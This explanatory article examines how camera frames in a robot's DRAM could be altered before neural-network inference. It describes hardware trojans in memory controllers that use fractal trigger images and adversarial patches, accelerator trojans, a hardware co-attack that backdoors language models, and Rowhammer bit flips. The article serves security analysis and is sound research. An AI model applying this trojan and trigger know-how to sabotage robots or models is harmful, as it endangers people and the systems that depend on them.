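# Tampering with camera frames in a robot's main memory before inference

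## Where is a camera frame between the sensor and the neural network?

A robot that steers by camera stores each picture, or frame, as numbers in its main memory, where a neural network reads them. This memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which holds each bit as an electric charge that leaks away and must be refreshed regularly. A frame usually stays in DRAM for some milliseconds before the network reads it. Anyone who alters the frame during that time changes the network's input without touching the camera, the scene or the network itself.

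A malicious circuit in the memory controller, which reads and writes DRAM for processors and other devices, could alter a frame in memory. Electrical disturbance inside the memory chips can also flip stored bits. An attacker could instead put a device on the wires between processor and memory, or plug a malicious peripheral into an expansion port. No one is known to have publicly demonstrated a tampered memory controller altering frames in a working robot, and the closest work emulates such a controller. How plausible such an attack is depends first on where the frame is stored, for how long, and in how many copies.

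### From the sensor to main memory

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes a road-following pipeline that ran on two robots, the Yahboom X3 and the JetRacer, a small car that carries NVIDIA's Jetson Nano computer board. The camera captures 30 frames a second at 640×480 pixels. Software keeps the lower half of each frame, where the road is, shrinks it to 224×224 pixels and passes it to ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, which outputs the coordinates of a point to steer towards. The network must finish its computation on a frame (inference) within 33 ms, and the motors must respond within 100 ms of capture.

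The frame starts as raw brightness values, each measured behind a red, green or blue filter. They leave the sensor over a serial link, which on most embedded boards is MIPI CSI-2. The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind the link, dates it to 2005 in *MIPI CSI-2* and calls it the world's most widely implemented embedded camera interface, with uses including drones and industrial systems. Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away* that the link in its standard form carries pixels without encryption or authentication, so a frame can be false before it reaches memory.

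On a Jetson board, a receiver takes in the CSI-2 signal and passes it to a video input unit. According to RidgeRun, a developer of camera drivers, that unit prepares the data for either system memory or the image signal processor. The image signal processor is dedicated hardware that turns raw sensor values into a normal colour picture and corrects noise and lens errors. Its output goes to a frame buffer, the region of DRAM that holds an image until software or an accelerator reads it.

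Frames take a longer route on recent Raspberry Pi boards. The camera receiver can write two versions of a frame to memory, such as one at full size and one scaled down, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Raspberry Pi PiSP Camera Front End (rp1-cfe)*. A separate image signal processor then reads the raw frame from DRAM, processes it and writes the result back, as described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Raspberry Pi PiSP Back End Memory-to-Memory ISP (pisp-be)*. The frame has therefore been in DRAM in both raw and processed form before an application receives it.

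The camera hardware makes these transfers by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes DRAM without the processor copying the data. The driver gives the device an address, the device fills the buffer, and an interrupt tells the processor that a frame is ready. Such a device could in principle write anywhere in memory. Many systems therefore include an IOMMU (called an SMMU on Arm chips), hardware that checks each address a device requests against a table maintained by the operating system and blocks requests outside the table. An IOMMU can stop a rogue peripheral from reaching the frame buffer, but the memory controller handles data after this check, so the IOMMU can't stop the controller from altering it.

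### How DRAM holds the frame

DRAM is organised as a hierarchy. *HOMARD* (2026) describes a channel as connecting the controller to one or more ranks, each a group of chips that work in lockstep. Each chip contains several banks, and each bank is a grid of cells in rows and columns. To read data, the controller first opens, or activates, a row, which copies its contents into a strip of amplifiers called the row buffer. Read commands then select columns, and the data leave the chips in bursts. Only one row of a bank can be open at a time, so if the next request is for a different row of the same bank, the controller has to close the open row first, which adds delay.

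The controller also translates each address into a channel, bank, row and column, using a fixed mapping function. An image that is continuous to software is therefore physically scattered over many banks. *HammerSim* (2026), a paper on modelling memory disturbance, describes this translation in some detail.

Ordinary PC memory has rows of 8 KB across a rank and bursts of 64 bytes, and with those figures the sizes are easy to work out. A full-HD frame of 1920×1080 pixels at three bytes a pixel (one each for red, green and blue) comes to

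1920 × 1080 × 3 = 6,220,800 bytes,

or about 6.2 MB. Divided by 8,192 bytes a row, that is about 760 rows. In a memory with 32 banks, the baseline in *Synthesizing Fast and Accurate Immediate-Response DRAM Latency Models with Agents* (2026), an even spread would put some 24 rows' worth of picture in each bank. At 30 frames a second the camera writes 187 MB every second. The low-power memory on many robot boards has smaller rows, so the same frame covers more of them.

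Because the charge leaks, the controller must refresh every row. *ColumnKeeper* (2026), a paper on another disturbance fault in DRAM, gives the usual refresh period as 64 ms for DDR4 memory and 32 ms for DDR5, with a refresh command every 7.8 and 3.9 microseconds respectively. Heat can shorten the period. A camera at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 ms, which is about one refresh period in DDR5 and half of one in DDR4. The next frame can therefore arrive before the controller has refreshed every row holding the current one. Refresh gives no protection against tampering in any case, because it renews whatever value the cell holds, right or wrong.

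### From the frame buffer to the network's input

Software usually makes several more versions of the picture between the frame buffer and the network. The source code of NVIDIA's *JetCam* (2019), a small camera library for Jetson boards, names each format. The camera delivers NV12, which stores brightness for every pixel but colour at lower resolution, so it needs only 1.5 bytes a pixel. A hardware converter turns this into BGRx, which uses four bytes a pixel, one of them empty. Software then drops the empty byte, and the program receives the result as an array. In the last conversion, just before inference, Nguyen and colleagues normalise the colour values with fixed statistics, which turns whole numbers into decimals, typically of four bytes each. The resulting array is the input tensor.

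The table applies JetCam's formats to the picture sizes in the pipeline of Nguyen and colleagues.

| Version of the frame | Pixels | Bytes per pixel | Size in bytes | Bursts of 64 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV12 from the camera | 640×480 | 1.5 | 460,800 | 7,200 |
| BGRx after conversion | 640×480 | 4 | 1,228,800 | 19,200 |
| BGR in the program | 640×480 | 3 | 921,600 | 14,400 |
| Lower half, resized | 224×224 | 3 | 150,528 | 2,352 |
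| Input tensor, 32-bit decimals | 224×224 | 12 | 602,112 | 9,408 |

Cropping is not listed as a separate version because it often needs no copy, since the program can start reading halfway down the image. The upper half of the first three versions then has no effect on the steering. Resizing can discard more pixels. With bilinear interpolation, where each new pixel is an average of four neighbours in the old image, shrinking 640 columns to 224 uses at most 448 of them. Other methods average over every pixel. A changed byte in an early copy may therefore never reach the network, whereas every byte of the 224×224 image goes directly into the input.

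The accelerator then reads the tensor. On a Jetson board, the accelerator is the built-in graphics processor (GPU). On Tegra chips, the family inside Jetson boards, the processor and GPU share the same physical DRAM, as NVIDIA's *CUDA for Tegra* explains, so programs can avoid duplicate copies. On a desktop PC with a separate graphics card, the frame arrives in main memory, and the program then copies it over the expansion bus into the card's own DRAM, which has its own controller.

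The shared design is more convenient for an attacker because the same DRAM holds the camera's frame, the data the processor uses during resizing, the GPU's input and the network's weights (its learned numbers). On the PC, an attacker in main memory must change the frame before it is copied to the graphics card, because later changes to the original don't reach the network.

In both cases, a change in DRAM has no effect if the processor or GPU reads the data from a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data. According to NVIDIA, the GPU in Tegra chips from the Xavier generation onwards can read the latest data from the processor's caches. The JetRacer's Jetson Nano is older, so anything the processor has prepared must be written to DRAM before the GPU can use it. The Yahboom's Jetson Orin NX has the feature, so its GPU might get a 150 KB input without reading any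 of it from DRAM. This is an inference from the architecture and depends on how the program allocates its buffers, but it makes it safer to assume that the full-size picture is in DRAM than that the small one is.

### Why a frame is an unusual target

Much of the research on memory attacks against neural networks concerns weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million of them, which take up about 45 MB as 32-bit numbers and stay in memory from when the program loads them until it stops. One successful change to a weight affects every later frame, or 108,000 frames an hour at 30 frames a second. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks and defences, notes that a little noise in either the input or the weights can change a network's predictions dramatically. Tampering with a frame can therefore have an effect comparable to tampering with weights,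 although the timing is very different.

A change to a frame affects only that frame. To keep a robot off course, an attacker would have to make changes repeatedly, each time after the camera writes the data and before the last relevant reader fetches them. Camera drivers make the data easier to find because they commonly set aside a few buffers at the start and reuse them in rotation, so the addresses may stay the same even though the contents change constantly. With four such buffers at 30 frames a second, old pixels stay in place for up to 133 ms, but changing them has no effect once the program has read them.

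The real timing is also less regular than the specification. A short log in the paper by Nguyen and colleagues, recorded with the attack switched off, has successive frames 54 and 62 ms apart, each taking 17 to 22 ms to process. If the camera kept to its 30 frames a second, the loop used fewer than six frames in ten, and changing a frame it skipped would have had no effect. The car moves at 1 to 2 m/s, so it travels 3 to 7 cm between camera frames. Whether one false frame can matter over that distance depends more on the control system than on memory.

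The effect of tampering depends on which copy of the frame is changed, and when. A change to the NV12 version carries through to everything derived from it, though resizing weakens it. Changing a copy that the program has finished converting has no effect. An altered frame could also affect later frames in at least one way. The Raspberry Pi's image signal processor can reduce noise using an earlier frame, which it also keeps in DRAM, so a false region in that stored frame could carry over into the next pictures, although nobody appears to have tested this.

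### Changing the stored bytes, or changing them in transit

Tampering can happen in two places, and the traces it leaves depend on which. One is DRAM, where an attacker can change the stored bytes. Lee and colleagues list electromagnetic pulses, lasers and Rowhammer, which flips bits in one DRAM row by activating neighbouring rows many times, as ways to do this. Every later read then returns the altered frame, whether by the network, a program that records video or an engineer who inspects the buffer.

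An attacker can also leave the stored frame alone and change the data as it is read, using a device on the memory bus or a malicious circuit in the memory controller. The network then receives an altered frame while DRAM still holds the true one. If a recorder reads the same buffer soon afterwards and the attacker does not alter that read, the recording shows the true frame. An investigator who compares the video with the robot's behaviour would probably suspect the network. Scanning DRAM for changed data would not reveal the attack either. If the attacker instead changes the data as the camera writes it, the frame in memory is false from the start, and no clean copy exists unless the hardware kept one elsewhere.

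The change an attacker makes to a frame matters as much as where they make it. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed to make a neural network give a wrong output. It usually adds a pattern δ to the image, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, so that no value changes by more than ε. An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one region of the image. It is designed to work on many different images and usually has no such limit on its strength.

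A perturbation over the whole 224×224 image changes all 2,352 bursts. It usually depends on the exact picture, which the attacker sees only once the frame has arrived and the 33 ms have started. A patch of 50×50 pixels occupies 150 bytes in each of 50 image rows, or 150 to 200 bursts, which is less than a tenth of the input. The attacker can compute the patch's contents weeks in advance.

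## How could a tampered memory controller find and change a frame?

A malicious circuit in the memory controller would have access to every camera frame stored in DRAM, because all data moving between DRAM and the rest of the chip passes through the controller. To change a frame, the circuit would first have to identify it within a stream of small, unlabelled reads and writes, of which the frame is a tiny part. Two papers, by largely the same researchers, describe how a circuit could do both. *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version of the method. *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) refined it and added a way to replace part of the image.

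Both designs are hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip, each with a trigger that activates it and a payload that does the harm. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) say they were the first to attack neural networks with such circuits. Tampering with an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer of a small network was enough to make it misread a chosen picture of a handwritten digit. They assumed the attacker knew all the network's weights. Zhao and colleagues considered this unrealistic and looked for an attack that works without knowing the weights.

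### An attacker who supplies only the controller

Chip makers buy many ready-made parts for their designs from other companies. In both papers, the attacker is one of these companies and supplies the memory controller for a neural-network accelerator. Everything else is trustworthy, including the network and the software that prepares it for the chip. The attacker doesn't know which network the customer will run or how that software will arrange the data in memory.

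An attacker who tampers with a memory controller may have to finish the malicious circuit before anyone has trained the network it targets. The circuit must therefore look for a feature common to almost all networks, and the data it inserts must work on networks the attacker has never seen. But the type, address and contents of every memory request pass through the controller.

### Finding the image in the traffic

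Hu and colleagues simulated the memory traffic of accelerators running several well-known image networks. The input image made up less than 1% of the data read from DRAM in every case, and less than 0.2% for VGG, a large classifier. The rest was weights and feature maps, the intermediate data that one layer passes to the next. The accelerator writes feature maps to DRAM and reads them back because its own buffers, typically 100 to 300 KB in the designs considered, can't hold them. A circuit that searched all this traffic for a trigger would waste power and often react to the wrong data.

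Their solution uses a difference between convolutional and fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, so it needs few weights but often produces a lot of output. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, so the layer needs many weights, and it produces little output. Most image classifiers start with convolutional layers and end with one or more fully connected ones.

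In VGG-16, a 16-layer version of VGG, the last layer reads 4.1 million weights and writes 1,000 scores, or about 4,100 values read for each value written. The first layer reads the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image and 1,728 weights, but writes 3.2 million values, or about 0.05 read for each one written. The ratio of reads to writes therefore falls by a factor of about 86,000 between the end of one inference and the start of the next. A controller can count reads and writes without interpreting the data, and the data it fetches after such a fall must include a new image.

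In simulations of three accelerators, including Google's TPU, Hu and colleagues found falls by a factor of tens of thousands or more at the last layer. Between other layers, the factor was mostly below 2. The pattern held for several families of classifier and for a variant of VGG with only one fully connected layer left. This is fairly strong evidence that the method works on ordinary classifiers, although all of it comes from a simulator in which only the accelerator uses the memory.

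### A picture as the switch

A trojan needs a trigger because altering every image would soon attract attention. The trigger could be a counter or an electrical event, but Hu and colleagues preferred a special picture because it lets the attacker choose when the trojan activates. On a robot, the attacker would presumably hold the picture up to the camera.

The image an attacker designs changes before it reaches memory, because the sensor adds noise and software then crops, resizes or rotates the frame. The controller also handles the frame in 64-byte bursts, each of which holds only a fragment. A trigger that depended on specific pixels in specific places would therefore fail, and a circuit that could recognise objects would be far too large to hide.

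The researchers chose a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Many of its fragments resemble each other, even after the image is shrunk or cropped. The circuit reduces each fragment to black and white, compares it with a reference fragment and counts the close matches. If there are enough, it activates the payload for a preset time, so detecting the picture once could affect many later frames.

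Hu and colleagues started with a trigger image of 900×900 pixels. Cropping it to 800×800 left the success rate at about 100%, and a random crop of 256×256, less than a tenth of the original area, activated the trojan about 89% of the time. Shrinking the image before cropping gave a success rate of about 95%. Rotation by up to 40 degrees gave 97.3%, and a harsh combination of cropping, rotation and blur gave 91%.

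These tests may overstate how well the attack would work on a robot. The pattern filled the whole image each time, whereas a poster in front of a robot would probably fill only part of the view, at an angle and with other objects around it. The memory layout is another difficulty. Hu and colleagues treat each burst as a block of 8×8 pixels, which fits a single-channel image stored in small tiles. A common layout for colour images stores the pixels of each row one after another, so 64 bytes hold about 21 pixels side by side. In the JetRacer's input tensor, which uses four-byte decimals, they hold about five. Such narrow fragments have much less shape to compare. The researchers expect the trigger to work with other layouts because it doesn't depend on exact positions, but they report no success rates for those layouts.

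The trojan must also stay inactive the rest of the time. With one reference fragment, 0.02% of the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers, activated it by mistake. (Zhao and colleagues give 0.2% in their text but 2×10⁻⁴ in their table, which agrees with the 0.02% in the 2020 text.) With two reference fragments, there were no false triggers on ImageNet or on two smaller collections of 60,000 images each.

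A false-trigger rate of 2×10⁻⁴ would be far too high for a robot, because at 30 frames a second it means a false alarm about every three minutes. With two fragments, the test on ImageNet found no false triggers, but when a test finds no cases in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For ImageNet that is one image in 427,000, or one false trigger about every four hours at the same frame rate. The researchers expect a much lower rate because the rates of two independent checks should multiply to (2×10⁻⁴)², which is one in 25 million, or one false trigger in nearly ten days of continuous running. It is uncertain whether the checks are independent, and how well photographs from the web represent the view of a robot that spends all day in front of the same tiled floor.

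### Zeroes and patches

The 2019 paper has only one payload, which Hu and colleagues kept as one of their two. The controller sets a random part of a feature map to zero as the accelerator writes it to DRAM, and the image itself is unchanged. Writing zeroes takes no storage and hardly any circuitry, and Zhao and colleagues point out that inserting chosen values into a write in time would be hard. Zeroing 30% of the data in the convolutional layers cut the accuracy of a ResNet, another common classifier, by 95%. In fully connected layers, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of zeroes, so an attacker could adjust the damage. The attacker can't choose what the network outputs, however. The weights remain intact, and the network works normally again when the payload stops.

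The second payload does change the image, to make the classifier give one particular wrong answer. It could store a complete picture of the wrong object and send that to the accelerator, but at 224×224 pixels the picture would need about 0.085 mm² of chip area, or roughly 9% of the controller. A smaller picture in the middle of a black frame saves space, but at 32×32 pixels it almost never worked.

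Hu and colleagues therefore used an adversarial patch of 16×16 pixels, which takes up 768 bytes at one byte per colour channel and covers half a percent of the image. They computed it in advance by searching for the patch p̂ that makes the target label as likely as possible over a large set of images:

p̂ = argmaxₚ Eₓ [log Pr(y | A(p, x))]

Here y is the label the attacker wants, x is an image, and A(p, x) is the same image with the patch applied. The expectation E averages over the images, so one patch can work on images it wasn't trained on. The researchers trained each patch against four classifiers together, hoping it would also fool others.

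On its own, a patch this small fails. The trojan therefore also erases the surrounding pixels:

A(p, x) = (1 − M) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask m is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, while M is 1 over a much larger region around the patch. The first term keeps the original image outside that larger region and sets everything inside it to zero, and the second term adds the patch.

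The test used ten patches for ten labels, each applied at random places in 1,000 images. An attempt succeeded only if the classifier chose the target label from 1,000 possible labels. The patches succeeded more than 80% of the time on the four classifiers used to make them and more than 60% of the time on four others. Without the erasure, they succeeded less than 2% of the time on all eight.

The erasure therefore accounts for most of the attack's effect, even though almost nine tenths of the original picture remains. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is probably because a classifier responds little to a patch much smaller than the image. The 60% result on unseen networks is weak evidence about networks of a different design. The four new classifiers, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet34 and ResNet152, are close relatives of VGG11, ResNet18 and ResNet101, which were in the training set.

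### How visible the change would be

In the experiments the trojan erased 256 consecutive bursts. At 64 bytes each that is 16,384 bytes, and a 224×224 image with one byte per colour channel has 150,528, so the erased part is

16,384 / 150,528 ≈ 10.9%

of the image. One row of pixels takes 672 bytes. The erasure is therefore a black band about 24 rows high across the full width of the picture, with a small, garish square in it. Anyone who saw the data that the accelerator received would notice it at once.

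Usually nobody sees the altered data, because the trojan changes them in transit and leaves the stored frame intact. The attack depends on this because the perturbation is hidden only by its place in the hardware, whereas a typical faint adversarial perturbation could go unnoticed by a human observer.

The data format also affects the band's height and colour. With four-byte decimals, as in the JetRacer's input tensor, 256 bursts cover only about six rows. The patch is taller than that, so the trojan would have to erase at least 672 bursts to clear the rows it occupies. The usual normalisation subtracts an average colour, so a zeroed region would appear as a flat, greyish band rather than a black one. Nobody has reported how well the patches work in that case.

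### What ran and what did not

No experiment in either paper ran the complete attack. A simulator produced the memory traffic for the first step. For the trigger and both payloads, the researchers altered images and feature maps in software and measured the effect in PyTorch, a neural network library. Separately, they described the circuit in a hardware language and synthesised it, using a design tool to turn the description into logic gates and calculate their area. Nobody fabricated the circuit or connected it to a working controller.

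The complete trojan with the patch took up 2,161 square micrometres, or 0.24% of the controller, and the version that only writes zeroes took up 0.09%. Both percentages overstate the trojan's share because they compare its area in a 28-nanometre process with the controller's estimated area in a 22-nanometre one. If area scales with the square of those dimensions, the complete trojan's share would be nearer 0.15%. Whatever the trojan's size, a builder who buys a finished controller design has no clean copy to compare it with.

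Timing is a more serious gap. Hu and colleagues argue that the zeroing payload should not slow the controller, because it acts on data already waiting in a queue, away from the slowest path through the circuit. They give no similar argument for the patch, which the trojan must insert into data on their way to the accelerator within the normal delay of a read.

### From classifiers to robots

The trojan can find the image only if the network ends in a fully connected layer, runs one layer at a time and sends its data through DRAM. Many robots don't meet all of these conditions. The steering network of Nguyen and colleagues, a ResNet-18, seems to meet them, but its last layer is tiny because it outputs two coordinates instead of 1,000 scores. The table gives rough figures for this network, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. The figures assume that each value takes four bytes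 and crosses the memory bus once.

| Network | Bursts read per burst written, last layer | Bursts read per burst written, first layer | Fall between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 1,000 classes | about 4,100 | 0.05 | about 86,000 |
| ResNet-18, two steering outputs | about 96 | 0.2 | about 480 |
| ViT-B/16, 1,000 classes | about 760 | 4.9 | about 155 |

The fall still occurs with the steering network, but it is much smaller, and the whole last layer takes only about 96 bursts to read. A cache could easily hold those 6 KB, and no reads of the layer would then reach the controller. A circuit tuned to the falls in the published simulations would miss such a network, and a more sensitive one would probably mistake other traffic for the start of an image.

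Most layers in a vision transformer resemble fully connected ones, but the model cuts the image into squares and processes them together. It reuses each weight for about 200 squares, which keeps the ratio of reads to writes low until the last layer. Some newer robot models generate words or actions one piece at a time and reread nearly all their weights for each piece, so long stretches of their memory traffic would look like the end of a classifier. Neither paper includes a test on a transformer.

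Hu and colleagues measured the image's share of traffic for Faster R-CNN, an object detector, which draws boxes around things in an image, but did not try the trigger or the patch on it. Many newer detectors use convolutional layers to the end, so they do not produce the telltale run of weight reads. A patch for a detector would also have to be trained differently, because a detector outputs positions as well as labels.

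Some accelerators fuse several convolutional layers and compute them in one pass, without writing the feature maps in between to memory. Both papers argue that the method still works on these accelerators because they compute the fully connected layers separately. This is plausible for the end of the network, but fusion also removes many of the writes that make the first layer stand out, and neither paper tests the method with fused layers.

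On a Jetson board, the biggest difference is that one controller serves the camera, the processor and the GPU. Their requests mix, so the ratio of reads to writes is a poor guide to the network's activity. A trojan might be able to separate the requests if each one identifies the unit that made it. It might also not need the network's pattern of reads and writes, because a camera writes to a few recurring addresses at a steady rate. That is arguably easier to recognise than the last layer of an unknown network. This is conjecture, since nobody appears to have tried either approach on a shared memory.

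Changing the camera's copy would remove the method's main advantage, which is that it needs no knowledge of the software. In the pipeline of Nguyen and colleagues, a 16×16-pixel patch in the network's input corresponds to about 46×17 pixels of the original frame, all in its lower half. The attacker would have to know the crop and scale when designing the chip, or make a patch that works across many crops and scales. Encrypting the data before they reach the controller would be a bigger obstacle, because the circuit could no longer recognise a trigger image or insert meaningful pixels.

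### Other malicious circuits

Other researchers have put trojans elsewhere in the accelerator, and most assume an attacker who knows more but has a simpler task. *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) describes an Input Interception Attack that replaces the whole image. The trojan keeps a false image in a separate memory, feeds it to the network in place of the next real one, then resets. The trigger is a rare value inside the network. To find it, the attacker runs 100 sample images through the network, which requires knowing its design and weights.

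The trigger fired on 20 of 1,000 images. On a robot at 30 frames a second, this would mean one false frame every 1.7 seconds on average, at moments the attacker doesn't control. Odetola and colleagues used two small networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs. Storing pictures that small takes little chip area. At 224×224, the same approach would need the 0.085 mm² that led Hu and colleagues to use the patch.

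A faint change over the whole image would be far less visible than a black band. In *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021) used a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that misleads a network on most images. They limited its strength to 5% of the image's maximum brightness. Adding it to 50,000 ImageNet photographs changed the labels of 84% to 91% of them, depending on the classifier.

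They avoided adding the noise to the pixels directly. A convolution with filter f has the property that

f ∗ (x + v) = f ∗ x + f ∗ v,

so it makes no difference whether the noise v joins the image x before or after filtering. Sadi and colleagues place rows of noise between the rows of the image in memory, repeat each row of the filter and move the filter down two rows at a time instead of one. The accelerator then adds the noise itself as part of its normal arithmetic, at the price of twice as many multiplications in the first layer.

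This hardware trojan needs help from software. In the experiment, which combined simulated hardware with real program code, a script with full administrator rights altered the machine code before it ran. An attacker with those rights could simply overwrite the frame buffer instead. A controller could in theory insert the noise, which is less conspicuous than the patch, without help from software, but it would need to store about 74 KB of it. By the area estimate for a full picture, that would take up nearly 5% of the controller, about twenty times the area of the trojan with the patch.

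The best evidence that such a circuit can run on real hardware comes from an attack on a model's weights rather than on camera frames. In *Evil from Within* (2024), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a trojan into a commercial Xilinx accelerator design and ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The trojan sits where data arrive from DRAM. It compares the address of each incoming block with a stored list and replaces selected weights before the accelerator uses them.

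Swapping 30 weights of a traffic-sign classifier made it read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign in 78% of cases when a special pattern covered 6.25% of the image. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%, and the trojan added no clock cycles. It increased the circuitry of the whole accelerator by 0.24%, coincidentally the same percentage as the memory trojan's, which has a different baseline.

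That attacker has much more to do. Once the product is in use, they must extract the network from a device, compute the false weights and load them into the trojan, for example during a workshop visit. Warnecke and colleagues think states and large companies could do this. Their experiment is relevant to camera frames because it shows that a circuit can replace chosen data between DRAM and the accelerator without delaying it, which Hu and colleagues only assumed. However, the addresses were known in advance, and the difficult part of the memory trojan is finding the image when its addresses are unknown.

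*TrappeD* (2020) describes trojan circuits that a dishonest manufacturer could add to a DRAM chip, rather than the controller, to leak data or to disrupt refresh so that stored bits change. Each chip in a rank holds only a share of every burst, so one tampered chip could damage an image more easily than it could draw a patch on it.

No follow-up from 2025 or 2026 appears to put the attack on frames inside a memory controller. Recent attacks mostly target the accelerator instead. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) tampered with software that generates accelerator circuits and ran the resulting circuit on an FPGA board. Their trojan counts inferences and then changes the scores in the network's last layer, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the image. In its most severe form, it cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84% to 10%, the level of guessing, with almost no effect on speed.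 The trojan also works without a trigger image, but the attacker then can't control from outside when it activates.

*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) still uses a special input. Its trigger is a computed sequence of 15 frames, lasting 15 milliseconds, that permanently saturates one neuron. The attack targets an unusual type of network whose neurons communicate in pulses, and the attacker must know which neuron carries the trojan to compute the sequence.

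The table compares the attacks that alter an image, the weights or the final scores.

| Attack | What it changes | What the attacker needs | How far the test went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Feature maps, or the image on its way to the accelerator | Control of the memory controller's design | Emulated effects, synthesised circuit |
| Odetola and colleagues | The whole next image | The accelerator's design, the network and sample images | Hardware designs for two small classifiers |
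| Sadi and colleagues | The image, by faint noise | Administrator rights and altered program code | Simulated hardware with real code |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Selected weights | The accelerator's design, later the network and access to the device | Working FPGA |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Final scores | Control of the software that generates the accelerator | Working FPGA |

Some of the newest trojans split the attack between the network and the chip. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) alters the weights so that at most three neurons react strongly to a trigger in the image, and a small circuit that monitors those neurons then changes the final scores. On ordinary hardware the altered network gives correct answers even when the trigger is present, so testing the network alone doesn't reveal the trojan. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and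 colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models, with success rates of up to 99.5% for triggers in the user's text. This shows that transformers can be attacked from the accelerator. But the attacker in that study has full knowledge of the model and reads its internal values directly, which a memory controller counting reads and writes can't do.

*HAMLOCK* reports that backdoors have been documented in other chips, including FPGAs for military use, but acknowledges that such incidents have not been widely observed in deep-learning accelerators.

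## Can Rowhammer change the pixels of a stored frame?

Rowhammer could flip bits in a stored frame, but it is a poor way to change a picture deliberately. Unlike a tampered memory controller, it needs no malicious hardware. The attacker runs a program that repeatedly reads certain memory addresses, which causes errors in ordinary memory chips. A malicious peripheral might be able to do the same. The attacker can choose which rows to disturb, but small physical differences between cells determine which bits change. No published experiment appears to have used Rowhammer on camera frames, so estimates of its effect on them rely on experiments with other data.

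### How repeated access flips a bit

Each DRAM cell is a tiny capacitor behind a transistor. To open a row, the chip raises the voltage on a wire that connects all the row's transistors, which makes the capacitors in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. Opening a row once does no harm, but if a program makes the controller open the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that the chip reads it as the opposite value. The next refresh then writes the wrong value back at full strength.

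Which cells are weak depends on manufacturing variations. In *Half-Double*, Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues ran the same attack on two identical Chromebooks and got 36 times as many flips on one as on the other. Attackers therefore usually hammer their own memory first to find which cells flip, then try to get the victim's data placed on those cells.

Attackers can't freely choose the direction of a flip either. A cell loses charge more easily than it gains it, so a weak cell usually flips in only one direction. Whether a charged cell means 1 or 0 depends on the chip. On four of the five phones and Chromebooks where Kogler and colleagues found flips, most flips went from 1 to 0. Hu, Brown and colleagues found the reverse in a graphics card's memory, where 347 of 379 flips went from 0 to 1 (*GDDRHammer*).

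Whether a bit flips also depends on the stored data. A weak cell that holds no charge can't leak any, and the contents of neighbouring rows affect the disturbance. Many controllers also scramble data before storing them, so the pattern in the cells differs from that in the picture. The Chromebooks' memory had built-in error correction (ECC), whose extra bits depend on the victim's data, so Kogler and colleagues couldn't rely on earlier tests. Instead, they hammered blindly and checked afterwards whether a useful bit had changed. A camera frame would be an even less predictable target, because its data change every 33 ms.

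Chips have become more vulnerable as their cells have shrunk. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) found that newer chips can have bit flips in more rows, and farther from the hammered row, than older chips from the same manufacturer. A single 64-bit word, which holds less than three pixels of a colour image at three bytes per pixel, could contain up to four flips.

### How many computers are vulnerable

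Most Rowhammer studies test a few dozen memory modules in a laboratory. For *FLIPPYRAM*, presented in February 2026, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues handed out thousands of USB sticks with an automatic test and asked people to run it on their own computers. They received 1,006 datasets from 822 machines, and 126 of those datasets (12.5%) contained bit flips.

| Memory type | Datasets | Datasets with flips |
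|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | 302 | 82 (27.2%) |
| DDR4 | 502 | 44 (8.8%) |
| DDR5 | 83 | 0 |
| LPDDR3 | 34 | 0 |
| LPDDR4 | 30 | 0 |
| LPDDR5 | 20 | 0 |
| DDR2 and unidentified | 35 | 0 |

The true share of vulnerable machines is probably higher. Effective hammering requires knowing how the memory controller distributes addresses over banks and rows, and the automatic tools worked this out in only 453 datasets. The tools also worked better on Intel processors than on others, finding flips in 15.8% of datasets from Intel machines and 1.3% of those from AMD machines. Longer tests found flips more often, in 30.7% of 60-hour runs compared with 4.7% of three-hour runs, though the comparison is not entirely fair because many of the 60-hour runs came from the researchers' own computer rooms.

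The zero for DDR5 is misleading because none of the tools in the test could attack DDR5. *TFL* (2026), a paper on attacking language models, reports that an earlier tool, ZenHammer, had flipped bits on only one of ten DDR5 modules. The paper explains that the controllers and the defences inside the chips make it harder to hammer DDR5 cells often enough, although the cells themselves are no sturdier.

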